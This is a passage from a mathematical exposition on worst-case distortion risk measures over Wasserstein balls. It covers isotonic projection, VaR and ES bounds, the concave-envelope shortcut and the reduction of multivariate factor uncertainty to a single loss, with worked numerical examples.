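$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\int_0^1\Big(x(u)-G^{-1}(u)-\frac{\psi(u)}{\lambda}\Big)^2du.$$

So the adversary wants the non-decreasing function closest in mean square to $G^{-1}+\psi/\lambda$. That function is the isotonic projection, which I write with an upward arrow:

$$(F^*)^{-1}=\big(G^{-1}+\psi/\lambda\big)^{\uparrow}.$$

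It remains to choose $\lambda$ so that $W_2(F^*,G)=\varepsilon$. A short argument confirms that this is enough. For every $F$ in the ball,

$$\rho(F)\le\rho(F)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\varepsilon^2-W_2(F,G)^2\big),$$

and $F^*$ maximises the right-hand side over all distributions, inside the ball or out. At $F^*$ the extra term is zero, so no distribution in the ball has a higher risk than $F^*$. If $\psi$ never decreases, the projection changes nothing and the simple shift returns.

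*Robust Distortion Risk Measures* (Bernard, Pesenti and Vanduffel, 2020) uses isotonic projections to solve the problem for general distortion risk measures over distributions in a Wasserstein ball with fixed mean and variance. Liu, Wang and Wang solve it without the mean and variance constraints, for Wasserstein balls of every finite order.

In the example, let $s=2.5/\lambda$ be the amount that the target adds to the two losses with weight. The target values are $0$, $1$, $2+s$, $3+s$ and $3.5$. Once $s$ exceeds 0.5 the last two are out of order, and the projection replaces both by their average, $3.25+s/2$. The squared distance from the model is then

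$$0.2\left[s^2+\left(0.25+\tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{s}{2}-0.25\right)^2\right]=0.3s^2+0.025.$$

Setting this equal to $\varepsilon^2=0.25$ gives $s\approx0.87$ and $\lambda\approx2.89$. The loss of 2 rises to about 2.87, and the losses of 3 and 3.5 both become about 3.68. RVaR is the average of 2.87 and 3.68, or about 3.27. The adversary raises the largest loss slightly, even though it has no weight in RVaR, because it limits how far the loss below it can rise.

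If a quantile function is flat between ranks $a$ and $b$, the loss takes that value with probability $b-a$, so the distribution has an atom there. Here the projection merges two losses into an atom of probability 0.4. An atom can appear even when the reference distribution is continuous. Suppose that the loss is uniform between 0 and 1 and the measure is RVaR between 0.5 and 0.75. With a radius of about 0.048, the adversary raises losses between 0.5 and 0.7 by 0.1 and raises every loss between 0.7 and 0.8 to exactly 0.8. The worst-case distribution is continuous except for an atom of probability 0.1 at 0.8, and RVaR rises from 0.625 to 0.72.

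Such an atom is an artefact of the measure's upper cut-off, so a risk manager who uses the worst case as a stress scenario should probably not read meaning into the exact value 0.8.

Pooling doesn't always happen. The five losses have a gap of 0.5 between 3 and 3.5, so the simple shift remains valid for RVaR up to a radius of about 0.32. The uniform distribution has no gap at rank 0.75, so the shift fails at every positive radius.

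The same method handles the investor in the experiments of Jaimungal and colleagues, who puts a weight of 7.5 on the worst tenth of outcomes and 2.5 on the best tenth. For the five losses, her nominal risk is 2.63. The best tenth of outcomes is half of the probability at a loss of 0. If the adversary raised only that half, the other half would become the best tenth and her risk would not change. The projection therefore raises the whole atom to 0.26. It also splits the largest loss, leaving half of its probability at 3.5 and moving the other half to 5.04. The worst-case risk is 3.84. Nearly all of the increase comes from the upper tail, so the investor's weight on the best outcomes makes little difference to her worst case.

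Replacing $h$ by $-h$ means finding the lowest risk instead of the highest, so the projection also gives best cases. For ES at level 0.6, the best case lowers the top two losses by 0.79 and gives 2.46. The weight $-\psi$ now decreases at rank 0.6, but the losses stay in order because the gap between the losses 2 and 3 is larger than 0.79. With a radius of 0.5, ES can therefore lie anywhere between 2.46 and 4.04.

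A suitable $\lambda$ exists at every positive radius for any distortion risk measure. Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard (2026) prove in *Robust distortion riskmetrics over Bregman–Wasserstein balls and their intersections* that the projection's distance from the reference falls continuously from infinity to zero as $\lambda$ increases. They also identify the exception, which is the best case of a measure of spread. For example, the expected absolute difference between two draws has a minimum of zero, reached when all the mass is at one point. The five losses have a standard deviation of 1.28, so at a radius of 1.28 the most favourable distribution has all its mass at their mean. Beyond that radius, the constraint no longer binds and no positive $\lambda$ makes the distance equal to the radius.

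### Computing the projection

To compute the projection, divide the ranks into $N$ cells, where cell $i$ has width $\Delta_i$. Replace $G^{-1}$ and $\psi$ by their averages $g_i$ and $\psi_i$ over each cell, and look for numbers $x_1\le\dots\le x_N$. At $p=2$ this is a weighted isotonic regression, the standard problem of fitting a rising sequence to data by least squares. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves it exactly:

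1. Start with the targets $g_i+\psi_i/\lambda$, each in a block of its own.
2. Whenever a block has a higher value than the next one, merge the two and give the merged block their average, weighted by $\Delta_i$.
3. Check the merged block against its neighbours, and stop when the values no longer fall anywhere.

Each merger removes a block, so there are at most $N-1$ mergers. In the RVaR example with $\lambda=2.89$, the targets are 0, 1, 2.87, 3.87 and 3.5. One merger gives the last two a common value of 3.68, and the algorithm stops because this exceeds 2.87.

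An outer loop finds $\lambda$ by bisection. The distance is 0.70 at $\lambda=2$ and 0.38 at $\lambda=4$, so the value that gives 0.5 lies between them. At $\lambda=3$ the distance is 0.48, which is slightly too small, so $\lambda$ lies between 2 and 3. About ten halvings determine $\lambda$ to within 0.002.

If the reference is a sample and $\psi$ is constant on each cell, the grid introduces no error. Otherwise, Liu, Wang and Wang prove that the computed value converges to the true one as the cells shrink. If the weight varies within an observation's ranks, that observation needs several cells because the adversary may split it.

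For other orders $p>1$, the averages give way to another kind of block value. On a block of ranks from $a$ to $b$, let $z_{a,b}$ solve

$$\lambda\int_a^b|z-G^{-1}(u)|^{p-2}\big(z-G^{-1}(u)\big)du=\int_a^b\psi(u)\,du.$$

The left side is the marginal cost of moving the block and the right side is the marginal gain. The worst-case quantile function is then

$$(F^*)^{-1}(u)=\sup_{a<u}\ \inf_{b>u}\ z_{a,b},$$

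up to its values at jumps. For $p=2$, $z_{a,b}$ is the average of $G^{-1}+\psi/\lambda$ over the block, and the formula is another way to write the isotonic projection.

At $p=1$ the squared terms disappear and the problem becomes a linear program. With $d_i$ for the distance that cell $i$ moves, the adversary solves

$$\max\ \sum_i\Delta_i\psi_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x_i-g_i|\le d_i,\quad \sum_i\Delta_i d_i\le\varepsilon,\quad x_1\le\dots\le x_N.$$

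For RVaR between levels 0.4 and 0.8, one solution raises the three largest losses to a common value of 3.67, which is also the worst-case RVaR. In the continuous problem at $p=1$, a worst-case distribution exists whenever the weight tends to zero towards both ends of the ranks. RVaR meets this condition because it puts no weight on the extreme tail, so the adversary gains nothing by moving mass to infinity.

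Combining a convex disutility with a falling weight makes the problem harder, because the objective is no longer linear in $x$ and completing the square does not work. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Worst-Case Distributions*, treat this combination when the decision maker knows the mean and variance but has no reference distribution. Their algorithm fixes the slope of the loss at each rank, multiplies it by the weight and projects the product. It finds the worst case for convex piecewise-linear losses under explicit conditions, but for general losses it finds only distributions that satisfy the first-order conditions, so a worse one may exist.

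### Value-at-Risk

VaR has no weight function to project, so a direct argument works better. Upper VaR at level $\alpha$ is the right-hand limit of the quantile function at $\alpha$, $\inf\{x:F(x)>\alpha\}$. It differs from ordinary VaR only when the quantile function jumps at $\alpha$. In the example at level 0.6, ordinary VaR is 2 and upper VaR is 3.

Suppose the adversary wants upper VaR to be at least $v$. Every quantile at a rank above $\alpha$ must then be at least $v$. The cheapest way to arrange this is to lift those that fall short exactly to $v$ and leave everything else alone, at a cost of $\int_\alpha^1(v-G^{-1}(u))_+^p\,du$, where the subscript $+$ replaces negative values by zero. The highest level she can afford is the $v$ that solves

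$$\int_\alpha^1\big(v-G^{-1}(u)\big)_+^p\,du=\varepsilon^p.$$

Liu, Mao and colleagues derived this formula for every finite order. At level 0.6 in the example, with $p=2$, it reads

$$0.2\left[(v-3)^2+(v-3.5)^2\right]=0.25,$$

and the solution is $v=4$. The top two losses both rise to 4, and upper VaR goes from 3 to 4.

Ordinary VaR has the same bound but never reaches it. When the top two losses equal 4, 0.6 of the probability still lies at 2 or below, so ordinary VaR is still 2. To raise it, the adversary must also move a little probability up from below rank 0.6. If she raises the top losses only to 3.9, she has enough budget left to move about 1.6 per cent of the probability from 2 to 3.9, and ordinary VaR becomes 3.9. If she aims for 3.99, she can move only 0.15 per cent.

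Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard show that this failure is general for VaR when the Wasserstein order is 2. Ordinary VaR never attains its bound, while upper VaR attains it at a single distribution. Any sequence of distributions whose ordinary VaR approaches the bound converges to that distribution. The distinction has little practical effect on the value of the bound, but a program that evaluates ordinary VaR at the computed worst case will return 2 instead of 4.

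The best case for VaR caps the losses at ranks up to 0.6 at a common ceiling, which is 0.89 for the five losses. Ordinary VaR can therefore be anything from 0.89 up to, but not including, 4, a range about twice as wide as that for ES. This is partly because the level 0.6 falls exactly on a jump from 2 to 3.

VaR also responds differently to a small radius. For a spectral measure the penalty is proportional to $\varepsilon$. For VaR at level 0.5 of a loss that is uniform between 0 and 1, the formula with $p=2$ gives

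$$v=0.5+(3\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$$

as long as $v\le1$. A radius of 0.01 raises VaR by 0.067, while it raises ES at the same level by only 0.014. The adversary needs to move only the thin layer of probability just above the median, and a small mass is cheap to move. Someone who reports VaR should expect even slight doubts about the model to have a visible effect on the worst case.

### Replacing the measure with a convex one

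A common shortcut avoids the projection by replacing the distortion function $h$ with its concave envelope $h^*$, the smallest concave function that lies on or above $h$. Since $h\le h^*$, the risk $\rho_h$ never exceeds $\rho_{h^*}$. The risk measure $\rho_{h^*}$ is spectral, so its worst case is its nominal value plus the usual penalty, $\varepsilon\,\|\psi_{h^*}\|_q$, where $\psi_{h^*}$ is the weight function of $h^*$. For VaR at level $\alpha$, and for RVaR between $\alpha$ and any $\beta<1$, the envelope is the distortion function of ES at level $\alpha$.

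For RVaR between 0.4 and 0.8 in the example, the shortcut gives worst-case ES at level 0.4. The nominal ES is the average of 2, 3 and 3.5, or 2.83, and the penalty is $0.5/\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.65$, for a total of 3.48. This overstates the true worst-case RVaR, which is 3.27.

When is the shortcut exact? For a given distribution, the two risks differ by

$$\rho_{h^*}(F)-\rho_h(F)=\int\big[h^*(1-F(x))-h(1-F(x))\big]dx.$$

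The difference is zero only if the quantile function of $F$ is constant on each interval of ranks where $h$ lies below its envelope. The envelope is a straight line on such an interval, so $\psi_{h^*}$ is constant there, and the worst-case distribution for the envelope shifts every quantile of $G$ in the interval by the same amount. Its quantile function is therefore constant on the interval exactly when that of $G$ is.

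If $G$ is flat there, the two measures agree at the envelope's worst case and the shortcut is exact. Otherwise, they disagree at that distribution. For $p>1$ the envelope has no other maximiser, and any sequence of distributions whose envelope risk approaches the maximum must converge to this one, so the original measure's worst-case value is strictly below the envelope's. Liu, Wang and Wang thus prove that for $p>1$ and any positive radius, flatness is necessary as well as sufficient for the shortcut to be exact, provided that $h$ takes its upper value at each jump (upper VaR satisfies this and ordinary VaR does not). They credit sufficiency to Pesenti, Wang and Wang's *Optimizing distortion riskmetrics with distributional uncertainty* (2025).

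Worst-case VaR at level 0.6 equals worst-case ES only if the reference quantile function is constant above 0.6. Here the losses above that level are 3 and 3.5, so worst-case VaR is 4, below the worst-case ES of 4.04. If both losses were 3.25, the reference ES would be unchanged and both worst cases would be 4.04. At level 0.8 only the largest loss matters, so the condition holds automatically and both worst cases are 4.62. The condition also holds for VaR at 99 per cent when the reference is a sample of 100 observations. It never holds for a normal distribution or any other with a strictly increasing quantile function.

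At $p=1$, flatness is still sufficient for the shortcut to be exact, but it is not necessary. In the example, worst-case VaR and worst-case ES at level 0.6 differ at radii below 0.1 and agree at every radius from 0.1 upwards.

Cai and colleagues prove that the envelope is exact for a broad class of sets defined by moments, as long as the cost is concave in the uncertain factors. This is because flattening, which replaces the quantiles over a stretch of ranks by their average, keeps the mean the same and cannot raise the variance. An adversary facing only upper limits on moments can therefore flatten without violating them. In a Wasserstein ball, flattening uses up some of the allowed distance unless the reference was already flat. Conclusions from the moment-based literature therefore don't carry over, including the conclusion that a production manager who overweights both extremes may behave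 as if she were risk-averse once she allows for ambiguity.

Liu, Wang and Wang prove that, for all orders and radii, the shortcut's error never exceeds $\rho_{h^*}(G)-\rho_h(G)$, the gap between the two measures under the reference distribution. In the RVaR example this bound is 0.33. The error approaches it as the radius shrinks, and falls to 0.20 at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 0.11 at $\varepsilon=1.38$, where the ball is large enough for the adversary to make all three top losses equal. The error is therefore largest when the decision maker mostly trusts her model and chooses a small ball, and most of what the shortcut adds is then the difference between two risk measures rather than an allowance for ambiguity.

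### Distortions that jump

The projection formula needs a weight function, and a distortion with jumps doesn't have one. Liu, Wang and Wang regularise the measure by replacing each quantile that has its own weight with an average of quantiles over a short adjacent interval of width $\eta$. They then solve the smoothed problem by projection and let $\eta$ shrink to zero. For upper VaR at level $\alpha$, the smoothed measure is RVaR between $\alpha$ and $\alpha+\eta$. They prove that the smoothed worst cases converge to the exact one, under a condition limiting the weight near the extreme ranks. If $h$ has finitely many jumps and is otherwise Lipschitz, the error for $p=2$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt\eta$. For VaR it is at most a constant times $\eta$.

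These bounds can be very pessimistic. In the example at level 0.6, the smoothed worst case is exactly 4 for every $\eta$ up to 0.2. The quantile function of the worst-case distribution is constant from rank 0.6 upwards, so averaging it over part of that range still gives 4.

For order 2 there is also a way to handle jumps without a limit. Let

$$T(t)=\int_{1-t}^1G^{-1}(u)\,du$$

be the contribution of the worst share $t$ of outcomes to the mean. Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard take the least concave majorant of $h+\lambda T$, which is the concave envelope of this sum. Its slope at $1-u$, divided by $\lambda$, is the worst-case quantile at $u$. *Robust distortion risk metrics with Wasserstein and Unimodal Constraints* (2025) also builds the envelope on a combination that includes the distortion, for sets with added moment constraints.

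The shortcut is wrong because it takes the envelope of $h$ alone, which ignores the penalty for flattening. This construction includes the term $\lambda T$, which accounts for the shape of the reference distribution.

Upper VaR at 0.6 is easy to check by hand. With $\lambda=10/3$, the function $h+\lambda T$ is 0 at $t=0$, 2.33 at $t=0.2$ and 5.33 at $t=0.4$. The line from the first point to the third passes above the second, so the majorant follows it. Dividing the line's slope, 13.33, by $\lambda$ gives 4 for all ranks above 0.6, as before.

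### Explicit approximations

Even a quick projection can be too slow, for example when a search has to evaluate thousands of decisions. For such cases, Liu, Wang and Wang construct a distribution without optimisation. They average the reference quantiles over each stretch where $h$ lies below its envelope, then add the envelope's worst-case shift. The result is usually more than $\varepsilon$ from $G$, so they interpolate linearly from the quantiles of $G$ towards those of the result, stopping at distance $\varepsilon$ from $G$.

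For RVaR between 0.4 and 0.8, averaging sets each of the top three losses to 2.83, and the shift raises them to 3.48. The resulting distribution is 0.70 away from the model. Moving only 0.5 from the model towards it gives losses of 3.06, 3.34 and 3.48, for which RVaR is 3.20. This distribution lies in the ball, so 3.20 is a lower bound on the worst case.

The envelope's value (3.48) and the Hölder bound with the original weight (3.29) are both upper bounds, and they are equally easy to compute. With the lower bound of 3.20, the true value must lie between 3.20 and 3.29 (it is 3.27). The Hölder bound is tighter than the envelope's for radii up to about 1.15, and looser beyond that.

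Their numerical tests use a distortion function that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992 to describe how people weigh probabilities:

$$h(t)=\frac{t^\gamma}{\big(t^\gamma+(1-t)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}},\qquad \gamma=0.7.$$

It overweights both extremes, so $\psi$ is high at both ends and low in the middle. The two reference distributions are a normal and a Pareto with shape 10, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For comparison, Liu, Wang and Wang compute the exact worst case at $p=2$ by isotonic regression on 4,000 cells. They set a tolerance of 0.05, or five per cent of a standard deviation.

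| Reference | Error at $\varepsilon=2.3$ | Largest error, $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 2.3 | Radii at which the bounds guarantee an error below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.035 | 0.151 | up to 0.066 |
| Pareto | 0.016 | 0.110 | up to 0.056, and from 2.076 |

The approximation does well for very small and very large balls, but a radius of 2.3 standard deviations is so large that few decision makers who distrusted a model that much would still use it as a reference. At the moderate radii in between, the bounds do not guarantee that the error is within the tolerance, and at some of them the actual error is two or three times the tolerance. Isotonic regression is safer at these radii, and for a single loss distribution it takes so little computation that the explicit formula saves little.

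## Reducing many uncertain risk factors to one uncertain loss

The simple shift and the isotonic projection both act on the quantile function of a single loss, whereas an input ball surrounds the joint distribution of many risk factors. Write $X$ for the random vector of factors under the model and $f(X)$ for the loss. The adversary may replace $X$ by any random vector $Z$ within $\varepsilon$ of it, where the distance is now

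$$W_p(Z,X)=\inf\big(E\|Z-X\|^p\big)^{1/p},$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing the two vectors and $\|\cdot\|$ is a norm that measures how far the factors have moved.

The risk depends only on the distribution of $f(Z)$. The set of loss distributions that the adversary can produce is the image of the ball under $f$. If this image is itself a Wasserstein ball on the line, the quantile solution applies unchanged. Otherwise the adversary must solve a transport problem in many dimensions, where there is no quantile function. Tam and Pesenti (2025) point out in *Bounds for Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* that explicit formulas for the multivariate distance exist only for a few families, such as normal distributions, and that the computation needed for numerical methods rises sharply with the number of factors.

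An output ball with the same radius $\varepsilon$ is not a valid substitute, because its radius doesn't account for how strongly the loss depends on the factors. *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport* (2022) points out that the correction to the radius also depends on its units. In some papers the radius limits the average squared distance, so doubling the loss multiplies the radius by four.

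### Linear losses

For a portfolio with weights $w$, the loss is $f(x)=w\cdot x$. The most it can rise when the factors move a distance of 1 is the dual norm of the weights,

$$\|w\|_*=\max\{w\cdot y:\ \|y\|\le1\}.$$

If $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean norm, so is the dual norm. If $\|\cdot\|$ is the sum of the absolute moves in the individual factors, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. If $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest absolute move in any one factor, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

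The image of the ball under $w$ is exactly the one-dimensional ball of radius $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ around the distribution of $w\cdot X$. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (2022) proves this for every order $p\ge1$ and compares it to the shadow of a Euclidean ball, which is a ball of lower dimension.

One half of the proof shows that every distribution in the original ball gives a loss whose distribution lies in the one-dimensional ball. However $Z$ and $X$ are paired, $|w\cdot Z-w\cdot X|\le\|w\|_*\|Z-X\|$. Raising both sides to the $p$-th power, averaging and taking $p$-th roots shows that the two losses are at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ apart in Wasserstein distance.

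The other half shows that she can reach all of it. Let $F$ be any distribution in the one-dimensional ball, and let $Y$ be a loss with distribution $F$ that is comonotone with $w\cdot X$. Choose a direction $e$ with $\|e\|=1$ and $w\cdot e=\|w\|_*$, and set

$$Z=X+\frac{Y-w\cdot X}{\|w\|_*}\,e.$$

Then $w\cdot Z=w\cdot X+(Y-w\cdot X)=Y$, so $Z$ produces the required loss. The distance between $X$ and $Z$ is $|Y-w\cdot X|/\|w\|_*$, and the mean of its $p$-th power is at most $\varepsilon^p$, so the distribution of $Z$ is in the original ball.

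This formula also turns a worst-case loss into a worst-case vector. For a spectral risk measure and $p>1$, inserting the simple shift gives

$$Z^*=X+\varepsilon\left(\frac{\psi(U)}{\|\psi\|_q}\right)^{q-1}e,$$

where $U$ is the rank of the portfolio loss. The adversary pushes the factors in the same direction in every state of the world, and pushes harder in states where the portfolio already does badly.

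Suppose an investor holds 3 units of one asset and 4 of another, and the model has five equally likely states. The losses per unit are $(0.4,-0.3)$, $(-0.2,0.4)$, $(0.4,0.2)$, $(0.2,0.6)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. The portfolio then loses 0, 1, 2, 3 or 3.5, as in the running example. With the Euclidean norm, the weights have dual norm 5, so a radius of 0.1 for the assets becomes 0.5 for the portfolio. At $p=2$ the worst-case ES at level 0.6 is 4.04, as before. The adversary attains this value by adding about 0.095 to the first asset's loss and 0.126 to the second's in the two worst states, which raises the portfolio's loss in each by $3\times0.095+4\times0.126\approx0.79$.

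The norm changes both the answer and the scenario behind it.

| Distance between two vectors | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Added to each asset's loss in the two worst states | Worst-case ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the moves | 4 | 0 and 0.158 | 3.88 |
| Euclidean | 5 | 0.095 and 0.126 | 4.04 |
| Largest move | 7 | 0.158 and 0.158 | 4.36 |

If the distance is the sum of the two assets' moves, the adversary moves only the asset with the larger holding. She moves both equally if the distance is the larger of the two moves, because moving the second asset as far as the first doesn't increase the distance.

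The two sets of distributions are identical, so the reduction is valid for every risk measure that depends only on the loss distribution, including non-convex ones. Liu, Wang and Wang use this to apply their one-dimensional results to portfolios. In the Euclidean example, worst-case upper VaR at level 0.6 is 4, and the adversary reaches it by adding $(0.12,0.16)$ in the fourth state and $(0.06,0.08)$ in the fifth. The radius $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ also depends on the weights, so robustness can change the choice of portfolio.

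### Bounds for losses that are not linear

Suppose $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $K$, meaning that $|f(x)-f(y)|\le K\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. The first half of the linear proof still works with $K$ in place of $\|w\|_*$, so the image lies inside the one-dimensional ball of radius $K\varepsilon$. For any risk measure that depends only on the distribution, the worst case over that ball is therefore an upper bound on the true worst case.

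The second half of the proof can fail. Tam and Pesenti take $f(x)=\sin(x_1)$, for which $K=1$, and a radius of 3. The one-dimensional ball contains the loss $\sin(X_1)+3$, which is always between 2 and 4, but no random vector produces it because a sine never exceeds 1.

*Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport* shows that when a single factor determines the loss and $f$ is invertible, the image of a Wasserstein ball under $f$ is exactly a ball with the same radius, provided that the distance between two losses is defined as the distance between the factor values that produce them. For $f(x)=e^x$, which isn't Lipschitz, that distance is the difference between the logarithms of the losses. With many factors, $f$ can rarely be inverted, because several factor vectors usually give the same loss. For losses that are Lipschitz only on bounded regions, Tam and Pesenti restrict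 the non-linear factors to such a region, in the adversary's distributions as well as the model's, and use the Lipschitz constant there.

They also give a lower bound. Split the factors into two groups so that

$$f(x)=g(x^{(1)})+\beta\cdot x^{(2)},$$

with as many factors as possible in the linear group. The adversary can leave the first group alone and move the second exactly as she would for a linear loss. She can therefore reach every distribution within $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ of the reference loss. For a measure with non-decreasing weight $\psi$, the two bounds are

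$$\rho(f(X))+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\|\psi\|_q\ \le\ \sup_Z\rho(f(Z))\ \le\ \rho(f(X))+\varepsilon K\|\psi\|_q.$$

The bounds coincide for linear losses, and also when the distance adds up the moves in the individual factors and the largest linear weight is at least the Lipschitz constant of $g$. In the second case, the adversary can do no better than move the factor with the largest linear weight, so it can ignore the non-linear part.

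To see how far apart the bounds can be, Tam and Pesenti simulate an investor who takes positions in 500 companies. She puts \$15 into the stock of some companies and buys three call options on the stock of each of the others. The returns have heavy tails and are strongly dependent. The table gives the bounds on worst-case ES at level 0.95, with the Euclidean norm, $p=2$ and a radius of 1.

| Companies held through options | Reference ES | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
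|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,165.3 | 1,196.9 | 1,196.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,203.4 | 1,234.9 | 1,237.7 | 2.8 |
| 250 | 8,537.0 | 8,567.7 | 8,751.5 | 183.8 |
| 500 | 11,205.5 | 11,205.5 | 11,505.5 | 300.0 |

The investor wants to know how much ambiguity adds to the reference risk. The bounds place this amount between 30.7 and 214.5 with 250 option positions, and between 0 and 300 with 500. Tam and Pesenti stress that even the widest gap is below 5 per cent of the reference risk, but this comparison makes the bounds look tighter than they are, because the reference risk can be calculated without robust optimisation.

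The true value in the last row is probably well below 300. The upper bound assumes that a fall in any of the 500 stocks costs the investor three times as much, even in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. But in those outcomes many of the calls are already worthless, so they can't lose any more value.

### When the reduction is exact

A decision maker only needs the worst-case risk to be the same over the two sets of distributions, even if the sets differ. Huang, Li and Mao (2026) call this property projection equivalence in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, and ask which losses have it for every reference distribution and every radius. The answer depends on the risk measures one wants to cover.

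To cover all measures that depend only on the distribution, $f$ must be Lipschitz and satisfy

$$\sup_{\|y\|\le\varepsilon}f(x+y)-f(x)=K\varepsilon=f(x)-\inf_{\|y\|\le\varepsilon}f(x+y)$$

for every point $x$ and every $\varepsilon>0$. In words, the adversary must be able to raise or lower the loss at the full rate $K$ from any starting point, over any distance. This is sufficient because she can then repeat the construction for linear losses, with a direction that depends on where she starts. In this class the two sets of distributions do coincide.

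Upper VaR shows why the upward half is necessary. Let the reference distribution put all its mass at $x$. The adversary's best choice is to move a share $1-\alpha$ of the mass, which can move up to a distance $d=\varepsilon(1-\alpha)^{-1/p}$. Moving the factors raises VaR to the largest value of $f$ within $d$ of $x$, while in the one-dimensional ball VaR rises to $f(x)+Kd$. These two values are equal for every $x$ and $\varepsilon$ only if the upward half holds. The same argument with minus VaR shows that the downward half is necessary.

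**Strictly convex norms.** A norm is strictly convex if the sum of two different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 2, as it is for the Euclidean norm. Suppose that $f(x)\le f(y)$. The two-sided condition gives a direction $d_x$ in which $f$ falls at the full rate from $x$, and a direction $e_y$ in which it rises at the full rate from $y$. The losses at $x+cd_x$ and $y+ce_y$ differ by at least $2cK$, so these points are at least $2c$ apart. They are also at most $\|x-y\|+c\|e_y-d_x\|$ apart. Dividing by $c$ and letting it grow gives $\|e_y-d_x\|\ge2$, which is possible only if $e_y=-d_x$. The same argument with $x=y$ gives $e_x=-d_x$. So $e_x=e_y$, and $f$ rises at the full rate in the same direction $e$ from every point.

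For the Euclidean norm, $f$ also can't vary in directions perpendicular to $e$. If a perpendicular step $u$ raised the loss by $\delta>0$, adding a move of length $t$ along $e$ would bring the total rise to $Kt+\delta$. The combined move has length $\sqrt{t^2+\|u\|^2}$, which for large $t$ exceeds $t$ by only about $\|u\|^2/(2t)$. For large enough $t$, the rise would then exceed $K$ times the length of the move, which is impossible. So $f$ is linear, and Huang and colleagues prove the same for every norm $(\sum_i|x_i|^a)^{1/a}$ with $1<a<\infty$.

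They also write that only linear losses remain under any strictly convex norm, but their proof doesn't show this and it isn't true. One counterexample uses the average of the Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute values in two dimensions, which is strictly convex. Under this norm, the loss $x_1+|x_2|/2$ has $K=1$ and rises or falls at that rate whenever $x_1$ moves alone, so it meets the two-sided condition without being linear. The last step of the proof requires that adding a sideways step to a long move barely increases its length, which fails here because the norm has a corner.

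When the distance is the sum of the moves, the class is much larger. It includes $|x_1|-|x_2|$, which has no linear part. The adversary can always raise this loss by moving $x_1$ away from zero and lower it by moving $x_2$ away from zero.

If the risk measure is monotone, meaning that a higher loss never gives a lower risk, the upward half of the condition is enough. Lowering the loss in any state cannot increase the risk, so the adversary can replace a target loss $Y$ with the larger of $Y$ and $f(X)$. This new loss is no further from the reference than $Y$, is at least as risky, and can be reached using only upward moves.

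A convex loss meets the upward condition exactly when it is a maximum of affine functions whose slopes all have the same dual norm:

$$f(x)=\max_i\{b_i+\beta_i\cdot x\},\qquad \|\beta_i\|_*=K\ \text{ for all } i.$$

At any point, the adversary can pick a piece that attains the maximum and move in its steepest direction, and the loss rises at rate $K$ or faster. Conversely, suppose that from every point $x$, $f$ rises at rate $K$ in some direction. Then some plane that touches $f$ at $x$ and lies below it everywhere has slope at least $K$, and by the Lipschitz property its slope is exactly $K$. Since $f$ is convex, it is the maximum of these planes, so it has the stated form.

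The class includes $\|x\|$, $|\beta\cdot x+b|$ and the largest loss among several portfolios with the same dual norm. It also covers constraints $a_i\cdot X\le b_i$ that must all hold at once with high probability. Dividing each constraint by $\|a_i\|_*$ gives all the slopes a dual norm of 1 without changing whether the constraint holds. Huang and colleagues use this to extend an exact treatment of such constraints from $p=1$ to every order.

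The upward condition isn't enough for best cases or measures of spread. If $X$ is always 0 and $f(x)=|x|$, a one-dimensional ball of radius 0.5 contains a constant loss of $-0.5$, which no $X$ can produce. The downward half is also needed in classification, where the adversary shifts the features of each case and the loss is $f$ multiplied by a label of 1 or $-1$, so raising the loss of a case with the label $-1$ requires lowering $f$.

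Huang and colleagues prove that the upward condition remains necessary when the only risk measure considered is upper VaR at any single level below 1 or, for $p>1$, the mean. The condition rules out every loss with an upper limit, including that of the investor who holds only calls, because she can't lose more than she paid for them.

The reduction can overstate the worst-case loss when the condition fails. Consider an insurer who pays the part of a claim above 1, so that $f(x)=\max\{x-1,0\}$. The two pieces have slopes 0 and 1, so the condition fails. Suppose the reference distribution puts all its mass on a claim of 0, and take $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The reference loss is 0 and $K=1$, so the one-dimensional ball gives a worst-case mean of 0.5. But moving mass to a larger claim adds no loss unless that claim exceeds 1. The worst distribution in the ball around the reference claim distribution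 moves one sixteenth of the mass to a claim of 2, which uses the whole radius and gives a mean loss of only 0.0625.

The reduction overstates the worst case by a factor of $4/\varepsilon$ for any radius $\varepsilon$ up to 2. This factor is 8 at a radius of 0.5 and 40 at a radius of 0.1. The overstatement is therefore larger when the decision maker trusts her model more and so chooses a smaller radius.

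The same example is exact at order $p=1$. The adversary can move a mass of $0.5/d$ to a claim of $d$, which gives a mean loss of $0.5(d-1)/d$. This approaches 0.5 as $d$ grows, because the first unit of movement, which adds no loss, becomes a negligible share of the distance.

Huang and colleagues show that, at $p=1$, the reduction is exact for any coherent risk measure with a finite worst case if $f$ is Lipschitz and there are directions in which its average slope over long distances comes arbitrarily close to $K$. (A coherent measure, such as ES, is monotone, scales with the loss, rises by 1 when every loss rises by 1, and is never larger for two pooled losses than the sum of its values for each.) Every convex Lipschitz loss qualifies, however flat it is near the reference. However, the worst case may again exist only as a limit, with a vanishing mass moving off to infinity.

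For $p>1$, reducing the factors earlier can help. If the insurer's claim is a weighted sum $w\cdot X$, she can project the ball onto the claim, which is exact, and then apply the deductible as a convex disutility in one dimension. In the example, this gives 0.0625 instead of 0.5. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* does the same. The prediction error is linear in the data, so the ball becomes one-dimensional before the loss function is applied. The loss function weights positive and negative errors differently unless the target is the median, so for other quantiles the loss itself can't be reduced exactly at $p>1$. The paper still obtains an exact penalty, but only after optimising over the regression's intercept.

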